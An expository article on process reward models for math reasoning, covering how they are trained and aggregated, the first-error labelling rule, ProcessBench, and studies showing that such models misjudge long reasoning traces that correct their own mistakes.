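# Why process reward models misjudge reasoning traces that correct their own errors

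## What a process reward model does with a reasoning trace

A process reward model (PRM) is a classifier that reads a written solution, usually to a math problem, and scores each step. The score is usually the estimated probability that the step is correct. Researchers built PRMs to check the work of large language models, and developers use the scores to choose between finished solutions, to guide a model while it writes, and to select or reward text for training other models. Most PRMs learned from short solutions in which mistakes go uncorrected. Newer language models write long drafts in which they often make errors and then fix them, and PRMs score these drafts inaccurately. Some give low scores to sound steps that come after a corrected mistake, while others give the mistake itself a high score.

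### Traces and steps

A trace is the full text of a model's reasoning on one problem. Scoring it piece by piece requires splitting it into steps, usually by a mechanical rule. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, and Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, split solutions at every blank line. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on its own line. A step is therefore a stretch of text that only roughly matches a unit of logic. It may be one line of arithmetic, a whole paragraph, or just a remark such as "let me check that".

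A short chain of thought is a step-by-step solution that doesn't revisit earlier steps. A long chain of thought is what a reasoning model writes. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, are language models trained to reason at length before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 produces both kinds of chain for each problem, a long stretch of thinking and then a concise response. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *ReasonFlux-PRM*. They found that in the thinking, the model goes back to earlier steps, tries other routes and revises its assumptions, which it rarely does in the response. The steps in the thinking are also less coherent. Here, a corrected error is a wrong step that a later step in the same trace identifies and fixes, or abandons for a sound approach.

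OpenAI does not publish o1's raw reasoning, so any test of PRMs on "o1-style" traces uses another model's text. Zou and colleagues, for instance, took their traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini Flash Thinking.

### How a step classifier learns

An outcome reward model (ORM) is simpler than a PRM. It gives one score to a whole solution and learns from whether the final answer is right. Its labels are easy to produce, since a program can compare the answer with the key. But the labels don't show which step of a wrong solution failed, and the ORM learns to treat any solution with the right answer as correct, even if some of its steps are wrong. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand a sample of solutions with correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, and found process errors in a substantial share of them, and more on harder problems.

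Training a PRM requires a label for each step. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI hired people to label the steps in PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or slightly misleading. In the main experiments, the researchers counted neutral as positive. The labellers stopped at the first wrong step, and most later work does the same. To avoid the cost of human labour, other developers generate the labels with a second language model or use Monte Carlo labelling, in which they sample completions from a step and check how many reach the right answer.

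Training starts from an ordinary language model. Zhang and colleagues removed the part that predicts the next word and put in its place a small module that outputs a single number, which they read off at the last token of each step. Write q for the question, r₁ to r_T for the steps, and z_t for the label of step t, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The PRM computes a score p_t, between 0 and 1, from q and the steps r₁ to r_t. The training loss is the binary cross-entropy between scores and labels, averaged over the steps:

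L = −(1/T) · Σ_t [ z_t · log p_t + (1 − z_t) · log(1 − p_t) ]

At each step, the label sets one of the two terms to zero. If the label is 0 and the PRM gives 0.20, the step adds −log 0.80, or about 0.22, to the sum. If the PRM gave the same wrong step 0.90, the penalty would be −log 0.10, or about 2.30. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset. Where labelling stops at the first wrong step, the sum stops there too, and T is the number of labelled steps. For an ORM, the sum has a single term, with the whole solution as input and the correctness of the final answer as label.

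Since p_t depends only on the question and the text up to step t, one pass over a finished trace yields all the scores, and later text cannot change an earlier score. A PRM of this design therefore scores a wrong step without the later correction in its input, but the error is still in the input when it scores the correction.

### What the scores are for

PRMs are most commonly used to rank finished solutions. In Best-of-N, a language model writes N solutions to a problem, and the one the PRM scores highest becomes the answer. PRMs became known for this use. Lightman and colleagues took 234 questions from recent American school and competition exams and had their model write 100 solutions to each. The PRM's choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM's choice and 61.3% for a majority vote. Those solutions were short chains of thought, without the long drafting that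 reasoning models do.

A PRM can also score steps earlier, during a search. The language model proposes several candidates for the next step, the PRM scores them, and the model continues from the one with the best score. Zhang and colleagues point out that this takes more computation than ranking. Unlike ranking, it also makes a low score final, because if the search drops a branch at a wrong step, the model never writes the later step that would have repaired it.

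PRMs are also used to select training data. Zou and colleagues scored 59,000 traces with several PRMs and, for each PRM, kept the 1,000 highest-scoring traces to train a smaller model. They also used their own PRM to supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model writes solutions and training pushes it towards the ones that score well. Used this way, a PRM that gives low scores to corrected errors would train the model to avoid writing traces that contain them.

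### One trace, four verdicts

Ranking two solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into a single number. This is called aggregation, and the choice of rule can matter a lot, as a small example shows. The problem is to count the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The trace and all the scores are invented.

| Step | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. | 0.95 |
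| 2 | That makes 53 in total. | 0.20 |
| 3 | So just over half of the numbers qualify. | 0.30 |
| 4 | Wait, the total counts the 6 multiples of 15 twice. | 0.90 |
| 5 | 53 − 6 = 47. | 0.95 |
| 6 | The answer is 47. | 0.95 |

These scores all seem reasonable. Step 2 is wrong, step 3 builds on the error, and the remaining steps identify and correct the double count. Suppose the same language model also wrote a three-step solution that leaves the double count uncorrected and answers 53, and the PRM gave each of its steps a moderate score of 0.70. Four aggregation rules are in common use.

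| Rule | Score of the trace | Six steps, answer 47 | Three steps, answer 53 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | the lowest step score | 0.20 | 0.70 | 53 (wrong) |
| Product | all step scores multiplied together | 0.046 | 0.343 | 53 (wrong) |
| Mean | the average step score | 0.708 | 0.700 | 47 (right) |
| Last step | the score of the final step | 0.95 | 0.70 | 47 (right) |

A trace can be misjudged even when each of its steps is judged sensibly. The PRM gave sensible scores to every step of the six-step trace, but two of the four rules still rank it below a wrong answer.

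Lower scores for the rival would hardly help, even though 0.70 is too high for a solution with an error in it. Under the minimum, the rival wins as long as none of its steps falls to 0.20. Under the product, it would win even if the PRM scored every step at 0.36, rating each one more likely wrong than right.

Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities because they define a solution's score as the probability that every step in it is correct. By that definition, 0.046 is a fair score for the six-step trace, which contains a false step. On their short solutions, using the product or the minimum made little difference. When the PRM picked from 1,860 solutions per problem, it chose a correct answer 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Lightman and colleagues also noted that the product slightly penalizes solutions with more steps.

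The mean and the last step aren't safe choices in general either. The mean got the example right by less than a hundredth, and would have selected 53 if step 3 had scored 0.24 instead of 0.30. It also dilutes uncorrected errors, because enough neat arithmetic after a wrong step raises the average. Using only the last step's score discards most of what distinguishes a PRM from an ORM. Zhang and colleagues compared the last step, the product and the minimum in Best-of-8 and found that the best rule depends on where the PRM's labels came from. The last step did clearly better than the other two with Monte Carlo labels, but worse with labels from people or from a language model acting as judge.

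### Three questions behind one number

Zhang and colleagues explain that reversal by what the scores estimate. A number between 0 and 1 beside a step can be an answer to at least three different questions, and a corrected error is exactly the case in which the answers differ. For the six-step trace they are these, with the middle row read strictly and the bottom row filled in with hindsight:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
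|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this step correct? | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Is everything so far correct? | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Will this trace reach the right answer? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The invented scores above rate the single step, which is what a PRM is officially meant to do. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same definition and notes that the labels need not reflect whether the model is on the right path. Even the label for a single step can be disputed. Step 3 is false but follows from step 2, so a labeller who checks only the inference would pass it.

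Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) respond to this difficulty in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* by labelling prefixes instead of individual steps. They argue that once an error has occurred, the correctness of any later step on its own is ill-defined. A prefix is the question plus all the steps up to some point, and its label records whether it contains an error, meaning a step whose conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Their scores are therefore probabilities of error, so a high score is bad. An error in a prefix stays in every longer prefix, which is why the middle row of the table never returns to "yes".

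That holds only for traces without retractions, as Jia and colleagues say. For traces with backtracking, they propose looking at the argument as it currently stands. They represent it as a graph, with a node for each premise or conclusion and an arrow from each node to whatever the model derives from it. A retraction deletes nodes. In the example, step 4 would delete the total of 53 and the remark about half of the numbers, which depended on that total. The remaining values, 33, 20 and an overlap of 6, are all correct, so the middle row would read "yes" again from step 4 onwards. The repair is attractive, but Jia and colleagues offer it as a conceptual extension, and they trained their PRM only on traces without reflection. Someone would also have to turn a rambling trace into such a graph before the PRM could score it.

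Whether a solution will eventually succeed depends on which model is writing it. After "that makes 53 in total", a model that habitually checks for double counting will probably still get to 47, while a weaker one probably won't, though the sentence is false in both cases. Researchers call a model that estimates this chance of success a value model. Monte Carlo labels measure the same chance, so a PRM trained on them is essentially a value model, as both Zhang and colleagues and *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) observe. This explains the reversal between aggregation rules. The chance of success at the last step already takes the whole solution into account, so multiplying it by the chances at earlier steps counts the same information repeatedly. Some developers combine the questions on purpose. The method in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment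 Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds a discounted credit for a right final answer to each step's own reward.

A PRM can end up judging the final answer rather than the individual steps, even if its developers didn't intend this. Zhang and colleagues examined where several public PRMs put their lowest score in each solution. For four of them, it fell on the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. They take this as a sign that tuning PRMs for Best-of-N makes them more like ORMs. The pattern suggests this but doesn't prove it, since a solution can also go wrong at the final step.

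This distinction determines which scores count as malfunctions. If a PRM's scores measure whether everything so far is correct, counting even errors that were later corrected, the PRM should score steps 2 to 6 of the example low. The trace then scores low under any aggregation rule, including one that uses only the last step. If the scores instead estimate whether the trace will reach the right answer, and the writer is good at catching errors, the PRM should score all six steps high, including the one with the false total. A PRM that has learned its labels well can therefore give low scores to sound steps after a corrected error, or high scores to the error itself.

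## The rule that labelling stops at the first error

Under the first-error rule, annotators either stop labelling a solution at its first wrong step or count every later step as wrong. PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of human step labels, shows why researchers adopted the rule and what the rule leaves out of the training data.

### How the labellers worked

Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K from a single model's solutions to competition problems in the MATH dataset. The model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4. In the first phase, which supplied about 5% of the labels, labellers judged several candidates for each next step. The solution then continued from a random candidate they had marked positive, or from a neutral one if none was positive. If every candidate was wrong, labellers could write the step themselves. This was cumbersome, so in the second phase the model wrote whole solutions in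 advance, and labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative. They could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution.

In the second phase, the researchers mostly chose solutions that their current PRM scored highly despite a wrong final answer. The PRM must have missed at least one mistake in each of these, so labels on them were especially informative. Only 13.2% of the solutions from this phase reached the correct answer.

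Lightman and colleagues deliberately stopped labelling at the first mistake, for two reasons. The first was to keep the comparison between PRMs and ORMs simple. For a correct solution, step labels and a single label for the whole solution both show that every step is right. For a wrong solution, both show that there is a mistake, and the step labels also show where it is. Labels beyond the first mistake would have given the PRM a larger advantage. The second reason was cost. When the answer can't be checked easily, a person judging whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway, so stopping there keeps the cost of the two kinds of label similar. Neither reason implies that the steps after a mistake are wrong, or that a PRM should give them low scores.

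Under this procedure, a labeller judged a step only if every earlier step in the solution had passed. PRM800K therefore contains no step marked correct after a step marked wrong, and no two wrong steps in a row. It includes labelled steps that follow an error only where a labeller overlooked the error, and those examples also train the PRM to accept it. The trained PRM still scores every step of any trace, including the steps after a mistake, but it extrapolates those scores from data in which the preceding text was nearly always sound.

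### Three ways to label one trace

In the six-step trace from the previous section, step 2 gives a false total, step 3 builds on it, and steps 4 to 6 correct it. Three labelling rules mark these steps as follows, with 1 for correct, 0 for wrong and a dash for no label.

| Labelling rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | 1 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| Everything after an error is wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
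| Credit for correction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Later work names the two parts of credit for correction. Error propagation is when a step inherits the mistake, as step 3 does, and error cessation is when a step ends it, as step 4 does.

Now suppose that two PRMs score the trace. Both give 0.95 to step 1 and 0.20 to step 2. The scores of PRM A then recover, with 0.30, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95 for the remaining steps, while PRM B gives 0.05 to all four. The training loss from the previous section, averaged over the labelled steps, comes out like this:

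| Labelling rule | PRM A (scores recover) | PRM B (scores stay low) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Everything after an error is wrong | 1.49 | 0.08 |
| Credit for correction | 0.14 | 1.55 |

If labelling stops at the first error, the two PRMs have the same loss on this trace, so training on it favours neither. Which behaviour emerges depends on the underlying language model and on what the PRM has generalized from error-free text. Labelling every step after an error as wrong would favour PRM B.

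Both versions of the first-error rule are in use. The annotators who labelled comparison data for *AutoPRM* (2024), a method that breaks problems into sub-questions, found the first significant error in each solution, then labelled the steps before it correct and the steps after it incorrect. They defined a significant error as a step whose reasoning is incorrect, or which makes the correct solution unreachable unless the model revises that step. Although the definition allows for revision, the later steps are still labelled incorrect if the model revises the error.

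In their first experiments, Zhang and colleagues, who developed Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, used Monte Carlo labelling with eight completions per step and marked a step wrong if none succeeded. They then deleted every step after the first wrong one from the training data. They argued that the validity of those steps no longer matters once an error has occurred, and that keeping them might confuse the model. They built the data for the released models by the same procedure, which implies the same deletion, although they don't state it again. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM therefore has the same gap in its training as a PRM trained on PRM800K, and its scores for steps after an error are also extrapolations.

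### A benchmark with the same blind spot

The standard benchmark also uses the first-error rule, so it may not expose the problem. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions, written by twelve Qwen and Llama models, to problems from four mathematics datasets that range from grade-school to olympiad level. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest error in each solution. Solutions were kept only if three annotators agreed within five attempts, and about 30% were discarded. The model under test must give the position of the earliest error or report that there is none. It receives an F1 score, here the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with an error and on solutions without one.

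The researchers test a PRM by using its scores to mark each step right or wrong, then taking the first step marked wrong as its answer. Later steps don't affect the result. With a cut-off of 0.5, PRM A and PRM B from the example both give step 2 as the answer and get full marks, even though they disagree completely about steps 4 to 6. A PRM can therefore do well on ProcessBench and still reject every sound step after a correction. The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K had an average F1 of 56.5, compared with 42.1 for the best existing open PRM they tested. This is good evidence that human labels help a PRM find first errors, but it doesn't show how well the PRM judges later steps.

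The solutions were also short, averaging 5.1 to 8.9 steps depending on the subset. Even on the olympiad-level problems, fewer than one in ten had 15 or more steps.

Among ProcessBench solutions with a right answer, the share with at least one wrong step was 3.5% for the grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. In some of these solutions the model may have corrected its error, while in others it may have reached the answer by luck or through a second error that cancelled the first. The annotations record only where the first error is, so they can't separate these cases.

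### Whether a score can rise again

Several recent PRMs model the relation between successive steps explicitly, which means that their developers had to decide what happens to the score after an error. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose a method they call Conditional Reward Modeling. For each step, the PRM estimates h(t), the probability that the reasoning enters a wrong state at step t, given that it was not in one before. A wrong state is one from which the trace can no longer reach the right answer. The probability that the reasoning has avoided a wrong state up to step t is then

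S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t))

They use S(t) to choose between partial solutions during a search, and they use its value at the last step to rank finished ones. No factor is greater than 1, so S(t) can never rise from one step to the next.

By this definition, a corrected error doesn't produce a wrong state, since the trace reaches the right answer. But the PRM computes h(2) from the text up to step 2, before any correction appears. Suppose it gives the false total an h of 0.80. Step 4 is strong evidence that the mistake was not fatal, but the formula has no term that lets this evidence raise the score.

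In reinforcement learning, the method penalises errors less severely. The reward for each step is log(1 − h(t)), so the false total receives −1.61 once, and a sound later step with an h of 0.05 receives only −0.05. Zhang, Shan and colleagues counted phrases such as "rethink" and "let's check" in the text of the model they trained this way. The phrases became more frequent during training, and accuracy on a 500-problem test set also rose. With an ordinary PRM, the count barely grew and accuracy collapsed early. So a score that cannot recover need not discourage a model from checking its work. However, the count measures phrases rather than corrections, so a model that rechecked only sound steps would score just as well.

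Jia and colleagues, who label prefixes instead of steps, take it as an axiom that errors are permanent, so a whole trace counts as wrong if any step in it is wrong. They call this the weakest-link principle and adopt it partly because it matches the first-error criterion researchers already use to evaluate PRMs. The benchmark's rule therefore also shapes how new models are designed.

Their main models learn without step labels. The PRM estimates the probability that each prefix of a trace contains an error. Training takes an average of these probabilities that gives larger ones more weight, and pushes it towards 0 if the final answer is right and towards 1 if it is wrong. This training signal conflicts with the axiom when a trace corrects its own error. Under the axiom, every prefix of the six-step trace from step 2 onwards contains an error. But the trace's answer is right, so training would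 lower the error probability of every prefix, including the one that ends with the false total. A PRM trained on many such traces would learn to accept the errors in them.

Jia and colleagues treat right answers reached through faulty steps as label noise. To test how much of this noise their method tolerates, they replaced up to 20% of the correct solutions in a training set with solutions that contained errors but were still labelled correct. The average F1 on ProcessBench fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. This is reassuring for MATH-level problems, where a comparable share of the ProcessBench solutions with right answers are faulty. The shares for the olympiad-level problems, 32.2% and 51.8%, are above the tested range. The test also again measured only the position of the first error, so it could not show what happens to scores after a correction.

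Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, do let a score rise again. They object that methods organized around the first error treat all later reasoning as invalid, although a later step may correct the mistake. In their model, the reasoning after each step is in one of two states, valid or containing an unresolved error. For each step the PRM estimates a break probability α, that the step turns a valid state into an invalid one, and a repair probability β, that it resolves or replaces an earlier error. If p is the probability of a valid state, each step updates it as follows:

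p(t) = p(t−1) · (1 − α(t)) + (1 − p(t−1)) · β(t)

If β is always 0, the second term vanishes, leaving the product from Conditional Reward Modeling with α in place of h. The difference is clear in the six-step trace. Let α be 0.80 at step 2 and 0.05 at every other step, and let β be 0 except at step 4.

| Repair probability at step 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (an error is permanent) | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
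| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

With repair, the false total still gets a low score and the correction gets a high one, which is what credit for correction requires.

β is hard to learn. Gan and colleagues took their step labels from a random fifth of PRM800K, where no solution continues past a wrong step, so these labels contain no examples of a repair. The PRM has to learn about repairs from a second set of solutions, labelled only for the final outcome. When a trace ends in a right answer, training pushes the final p up, which it can do by raising β at step 4 or by lowering α at step 2. The outcome label provides no evidence for one change over the other. The step labels help indirectly by teaching the PRM what a break looks like in short solutions.

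Gan and colleagues report average improvements over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM of 5.6% in beam search (which keeps several partial solutions at once) and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. The approach looks promising, but these gains don't show whether β rises at the steps where a model corrects itself, since better estimates of α or the additional outcome labels could also explain them.

### When the rule makes sense

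A reasonable defence of the first-error rule is that careful annotators can disagree about how to label steps that follow correctly from a mistake, so forcing them to choose would add noise to the labels. Zheng and colleagues give this disagreement as their reason for asking only about the earliest error.

The rule also loses little information if models seldom recover from their mistakes. This was largely true in PRM800K, partly because the researchers had picked solutions with wrong answers, in which the model had not recovered by the end.

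Finally, some users, such as those checking a finished proof, want a verifier to report every flaw, even a gap in the argument for a true conclusion. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a verifier for written proofs whose training labels come from Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check each inference. The labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true. The experts who annotated ProcessBench ignored such a gap unless it undermined the solution, and the verifier often flagged an error earlier than they did. In one training run, the number of these early flags rose from 158 at the first of three checkpoints to 379 at the last. The developers think this difference in convention explains most of the verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench, but they have not tested this. The stricter convention is sensible for a proof that someone intends to publish. Some verifiers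 that write out a critique also stop at the first mistake.

These arguments are much weaker for the long traces of reasoning models. The ambiguity that Zheng and colleagues describe affects steps that build on the error, like step 3 of the example. Step 4 correctly identifies the error in the total instead of building on it, so an annotator can label it without deciding what "correct" means for step 3. Reasoning models also often check and revise their work, so labellers can no longer ignore recovery as rare. The comparison with a proof checker is weaker because a published proof asserts all of its steps, whereas a draft contains claims that the writer later withdraws. Flagging a withdrawn claim may still be useful, but a verdict on the draft's conclusion should depend on the claims that remain.

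The rule saves labelling effort, but it can leave most of a trace unlabelled. Zheng and colleagues found that many first errors come early, often within the first four steps on easier problems and the first six on harder ones. If a 60-step trace goes wrong at step 4, the rule labels the first four steps and leaves out the other 56, including any later attempt to find and fix the mistake.

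## Yang and colleagues: traces with and without corrected errors

ProcessBench doesn't score anything a PRM does after the first error, so it can't measure the effect of corrected errors. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested this effect in *Beyond the First Error*, using two sets of solutions to mathematics problems. Every solution ends in the right answer, but those in the error-free set contain only correct steps, while those in the reflection-based set contain wrong steps and later correct them. The researchers measured how often three open PRMs, each with about 7 billion parameters, judged the solutions correct.

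| PRM | No wrong steps | Corrected errors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

Zhang and colleagues trained the Qwen model, apparently on data that stops at the first wrong step. The Skywork model comes from the Skywork o1 team, and MathShepherd-PRM-7B was trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of Monte Carlo labels. All three models did worse on the traces with corrected errors, and MathShepherd-PRM-7B rejected nearly three quarters of them.

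Every solution in both sets should be judged correct, so the test can only detect a PRM that rejects too many solutions. A program that approved every solution would score 1.00 on both sets. The small drop for Qwen's PRM could therefore mean either that it recognizes corrections or that it missed the errors.

### How step scores became a verdict

Yang and colleagues don't report how many solutions each set contains, how long the solutions are or which model wrote them. They also don't give the rule they used to turn step scores into a verdict on the whole solution, and what the table means depends on that rule.

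Suppose a solution passes only if its lowest step score is above 0.5. A PRM that scored every step correctly would then reject every trace with a corrected error, so its accuracy would be 1.00 on the traces without corrected errors and 0 on the traces with them. This large drop would be a sign of good step scores, and the fault would lie entirely in how the scores are combined. Jia and colleagues' weakest-link principle, under which one wrong step makes the whole trace wrong, has the same consequence.

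If the verdict depends only on the last step's score, the drop reflects a fault in the scores themselves. The last step of these traces states a right answer, so a low score for that step suggests that the earlier error still affects the PRM after the correction. In the six-step example, PRM A would accept the trace based on its last score because its scores recover, while PRM B would reject it because its scores stay low. If the verdict used the minimum score instead, both would reject the trace.

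Yang and colleagues rank solutions by the last step's score later in the paper, so they may well have used that score here too. If so, the table is good evidence that two of the three PRMs score the rest of a trace lower because of an error, even after it has been corrected. The table shows very little if they used the minimum step score instead.

Length may also contribute. Suppose that every step has to pass and that the PRM is equally likely to reject any sound step. If the traces with corrected errors are twice as long as the others, acceptance falls from 0.93 to 0.86 for Skywork and from 0.79 to 0.62 for MathShepherd, even without counting the wrong steps. Solutions with errors probably also come from harder problems. A cleaner test would remove the error and its correction from each trace that has them, then compare the PRM's verdicts on the two versions.

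### Which steps the PRMs accept

A second experiment in the same paper scores individual steps, so it involves no aggregation. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 2,000 long chains of thought and had it write 800 solutions. The problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 harder ones. The model's traces average 13 steps for MATH500 and 26 for AIME, with 400 to 500 tokens per step. OpenAI's o1 and human annotators together labeled each step.

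Recall is the share of correct steps that a PRM accepts, and precision is the share of accepted steps that are correct. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two, so its values aren't comparable with those from ProcessBench. The last two rows of the table show PRMs that the researchers fine-tuned on public datasets.

| PRM | Recall | Precision | F1 | Wrong steps accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
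| MathShepherd-7B | 0.376 | 0.863 | 0.523 | 9% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.351 | 0.936 | 0.512 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.972 | 0.634 | 0.768 | 84% |
| Fine-tuned on PRM800K | 0.963 | 0.640 | 0.758 | 81% |
| Fine-tuned on Math-Shepherd | 0.994 | 0.613 | 0.758 | 94% |

The estimates in the last column follow from precision and recall once the share of correct steps in the test set is known. The paper doesn't give that share, but it does imply a limit. The PRM in the bottom row accepted 99.4% of the correct steps, and these made up 61.3% of everything it accepted. Correct steps therefore can't exceed 0.613/0.994, or about 62%, of the total. The column assumes 60%. If only half of the steps were correct, the estimates for the three permissive PRMs would fall to between 54% and 63%. (The printed F1 for the PRM800K model is slightly off, since its precision and recall give 0.769.)

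MathShepherd-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B reject almost two thirds of the sound steps, while the other three PRMs accept nearly every step, sound or not. With 60% of the steps sound, a program that approved every step would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75, which is only slightly below the F1 of these three. So in the paired test, where Qwen got 0.88, it probably passed many of the traces because it didn't penalize their errors.

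These numbers also show that when the Qwen and PRM800K models, which were trained under the first-error rule, extrapolate to the steps after an error, they tend to accept them on these traces. At least 38% of the steps in this test are wrong, or about five per trace, and only one of those can be the first error. Most of the wrong steps that the two models accept must therefore come after it.

The released MathShepherd-7B, trained on the Math-Shepherd dataset, accepts 38% of the correct steps, while the PRM that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on the same dataset accepts 99%. So the labels alone don't determine which way a PRM errs. The underlying language model and the training settings are likely causes, but Yang and colleagues don't separate their effects. The cut-off for accepting a step may also matter, but they don't report it. A PRM whose scores all run low would look strict at a cut-off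 of 0.5 but might look balanced at 0.3.

The figures for Skywork's PRM are the hardest to reconcile. It accepted 93% of the error-free solutions in the paired test, but only 35% of the sound steps here. Its rejections may be concentrated in traces that contain an error, as the paired test suggests. The error-free solutions may also have been much easier, or the PRM may reject many steps in the middle of a trace and still accept the trace at the end. Separate recall figures for sound steps before and after an error would settle this, but Yang and colleagues report only the combined figure.

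A PRM's strictness is also a weak indicator of how well it ranks solutions, because ranking depends on relative scores. When the PRMs chose among 64 solutions per MATH500 problem, the strict MathShepherd-7B got 77.8% right and the permissive Qwen model got 77.6%.

### Over-crediting

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, found the same permissiveness on PRMBench, a benchmark that tests how well PRMs judge individual steps. Qwen's PRM accepted 95.4% of the correct steps but rejected only 30.7% of the wrong ones. The corresponding figures for ReasonEval-7B were 95.5% and 21.2%. Not every PRM in the comparison was this permissive. GenPRM-7B, which writes out its verdicts in words, accepted only 52.3% of the correct steps.

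Agrawal and colleagues attribute this over-crediting mainly to an imbalance in the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are. Training a PRM on such data with the usual cross-entropy loss pushes it towards accepting steps.

They also argue that accepting wrong reasoning does more damage than rejecting sound reasoning. Their analysis treats the PRM as giving a yes-or-no verdict on each solution, with Best-of-N picking any solution that passes. Let p be the share of solutions that are right, α the share of wrong solutions that the PRM accepts, and β the share of right solutions that it rejects. As N grows, the chance that the chosen solution is right approaches

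p(1 − β) / [ p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α ]

If β is 0, p is 0.2 and the PRM accepts 70% of the wrong solutions (α), this limit is 26%, however many solutions the model writes. Halving α to 35% raises the limit to 42%. If α is 0 instead, the limit is 100% for any β below 1. Even a PRM that rejects half of the right solutions would then choose correctly 65% of the time from 10 solutions and more than 99% of the time from 50. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false rejections only slow the search down, while false acceptances limit how accurate it can become.

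The conclusion about false rejections holds only when α is exactly 0, and no PRM they tested had an α of 0. With p at 0.2 and α at 0.3, the limit is 45% if the PRM accepts every right solution. If it rejects 73% of them, as MathShepherd did with the traces that contained corrected errors, the limit falls to 18%, below the 20% expected from choosing at random. On hard problems, where most right solutions may contain a corrected error, wrongful rejection can do as much harm as over-crediting.

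Their remedy, a training method called PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of candidate steps that follow the same text, one correct and one wrong. The loss is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the correct and wrong steps and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss therefore depends only on the gap between the two scores. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. The researchers created more by using later steps from the same solution as wrong candidates for the current position. Such a step is usually true and relevant, but it comes too early. This brought the total to roughly 220,000 pairs.

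Starting from Qwen's PRM, the method reduced the share of wrong steps accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. Agrawal and colleagues also report better results in Best-of-N and guided search, both with solutions from ordinary instruction-tuned models rather than reasoning models. The final model's F1 was 64.8 on both olympiad-level subsets of ProcessBench, slightly below the original PRM's 66.1 and 66.7.

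One of their control experiments casts doubt on imbalance as the main cause. They fine-tuned Qwen's PRM on the same paired data with the ordinary loss, so that half of the examples were wrong steps. The share of wrong steps accepted fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%, compared with 61.8% under the pairwise loss. Balanced data might have helped more if the PRM had been trained on it from the start. Still, the result suggests that the training objective matters as well as the mix of labels. PRISM also doesn't fill the gap left by the first-error rule, because its pairs come from PRM800K.

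### Labelling the steps after an error

Yang and colleagues tried to fill that gap with labels that give credit for correction. Their Error Propagation rule labels a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake. Their Error Cessation rule labels a step correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new approach that is free of errors.

The researchers wrote both rules into a prompt for o1, which labelled every step of every trace. In the paper's worked example, the task is to find which of five runners had the second highest average speed, and the trace has 11 steps. Step 5 divides 2.5 by 4 instead of 4 by 2.5, which gives Briana a speed of 0.625 instead of 1.6. Step 6 ranks the runners using the wrong speed and puts Carla second. Step 7 opens with "Wait a minute", but it compares the same numbers and puts Carla second again. Step 8 rechecks the divisions but repeats the reversed one and states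 that it is correct. Step 9 is the first to identify the reversed division as an error, and it moves Briana into second place. o1 labelled steps 5 to 8 wrong and the other seven correct.

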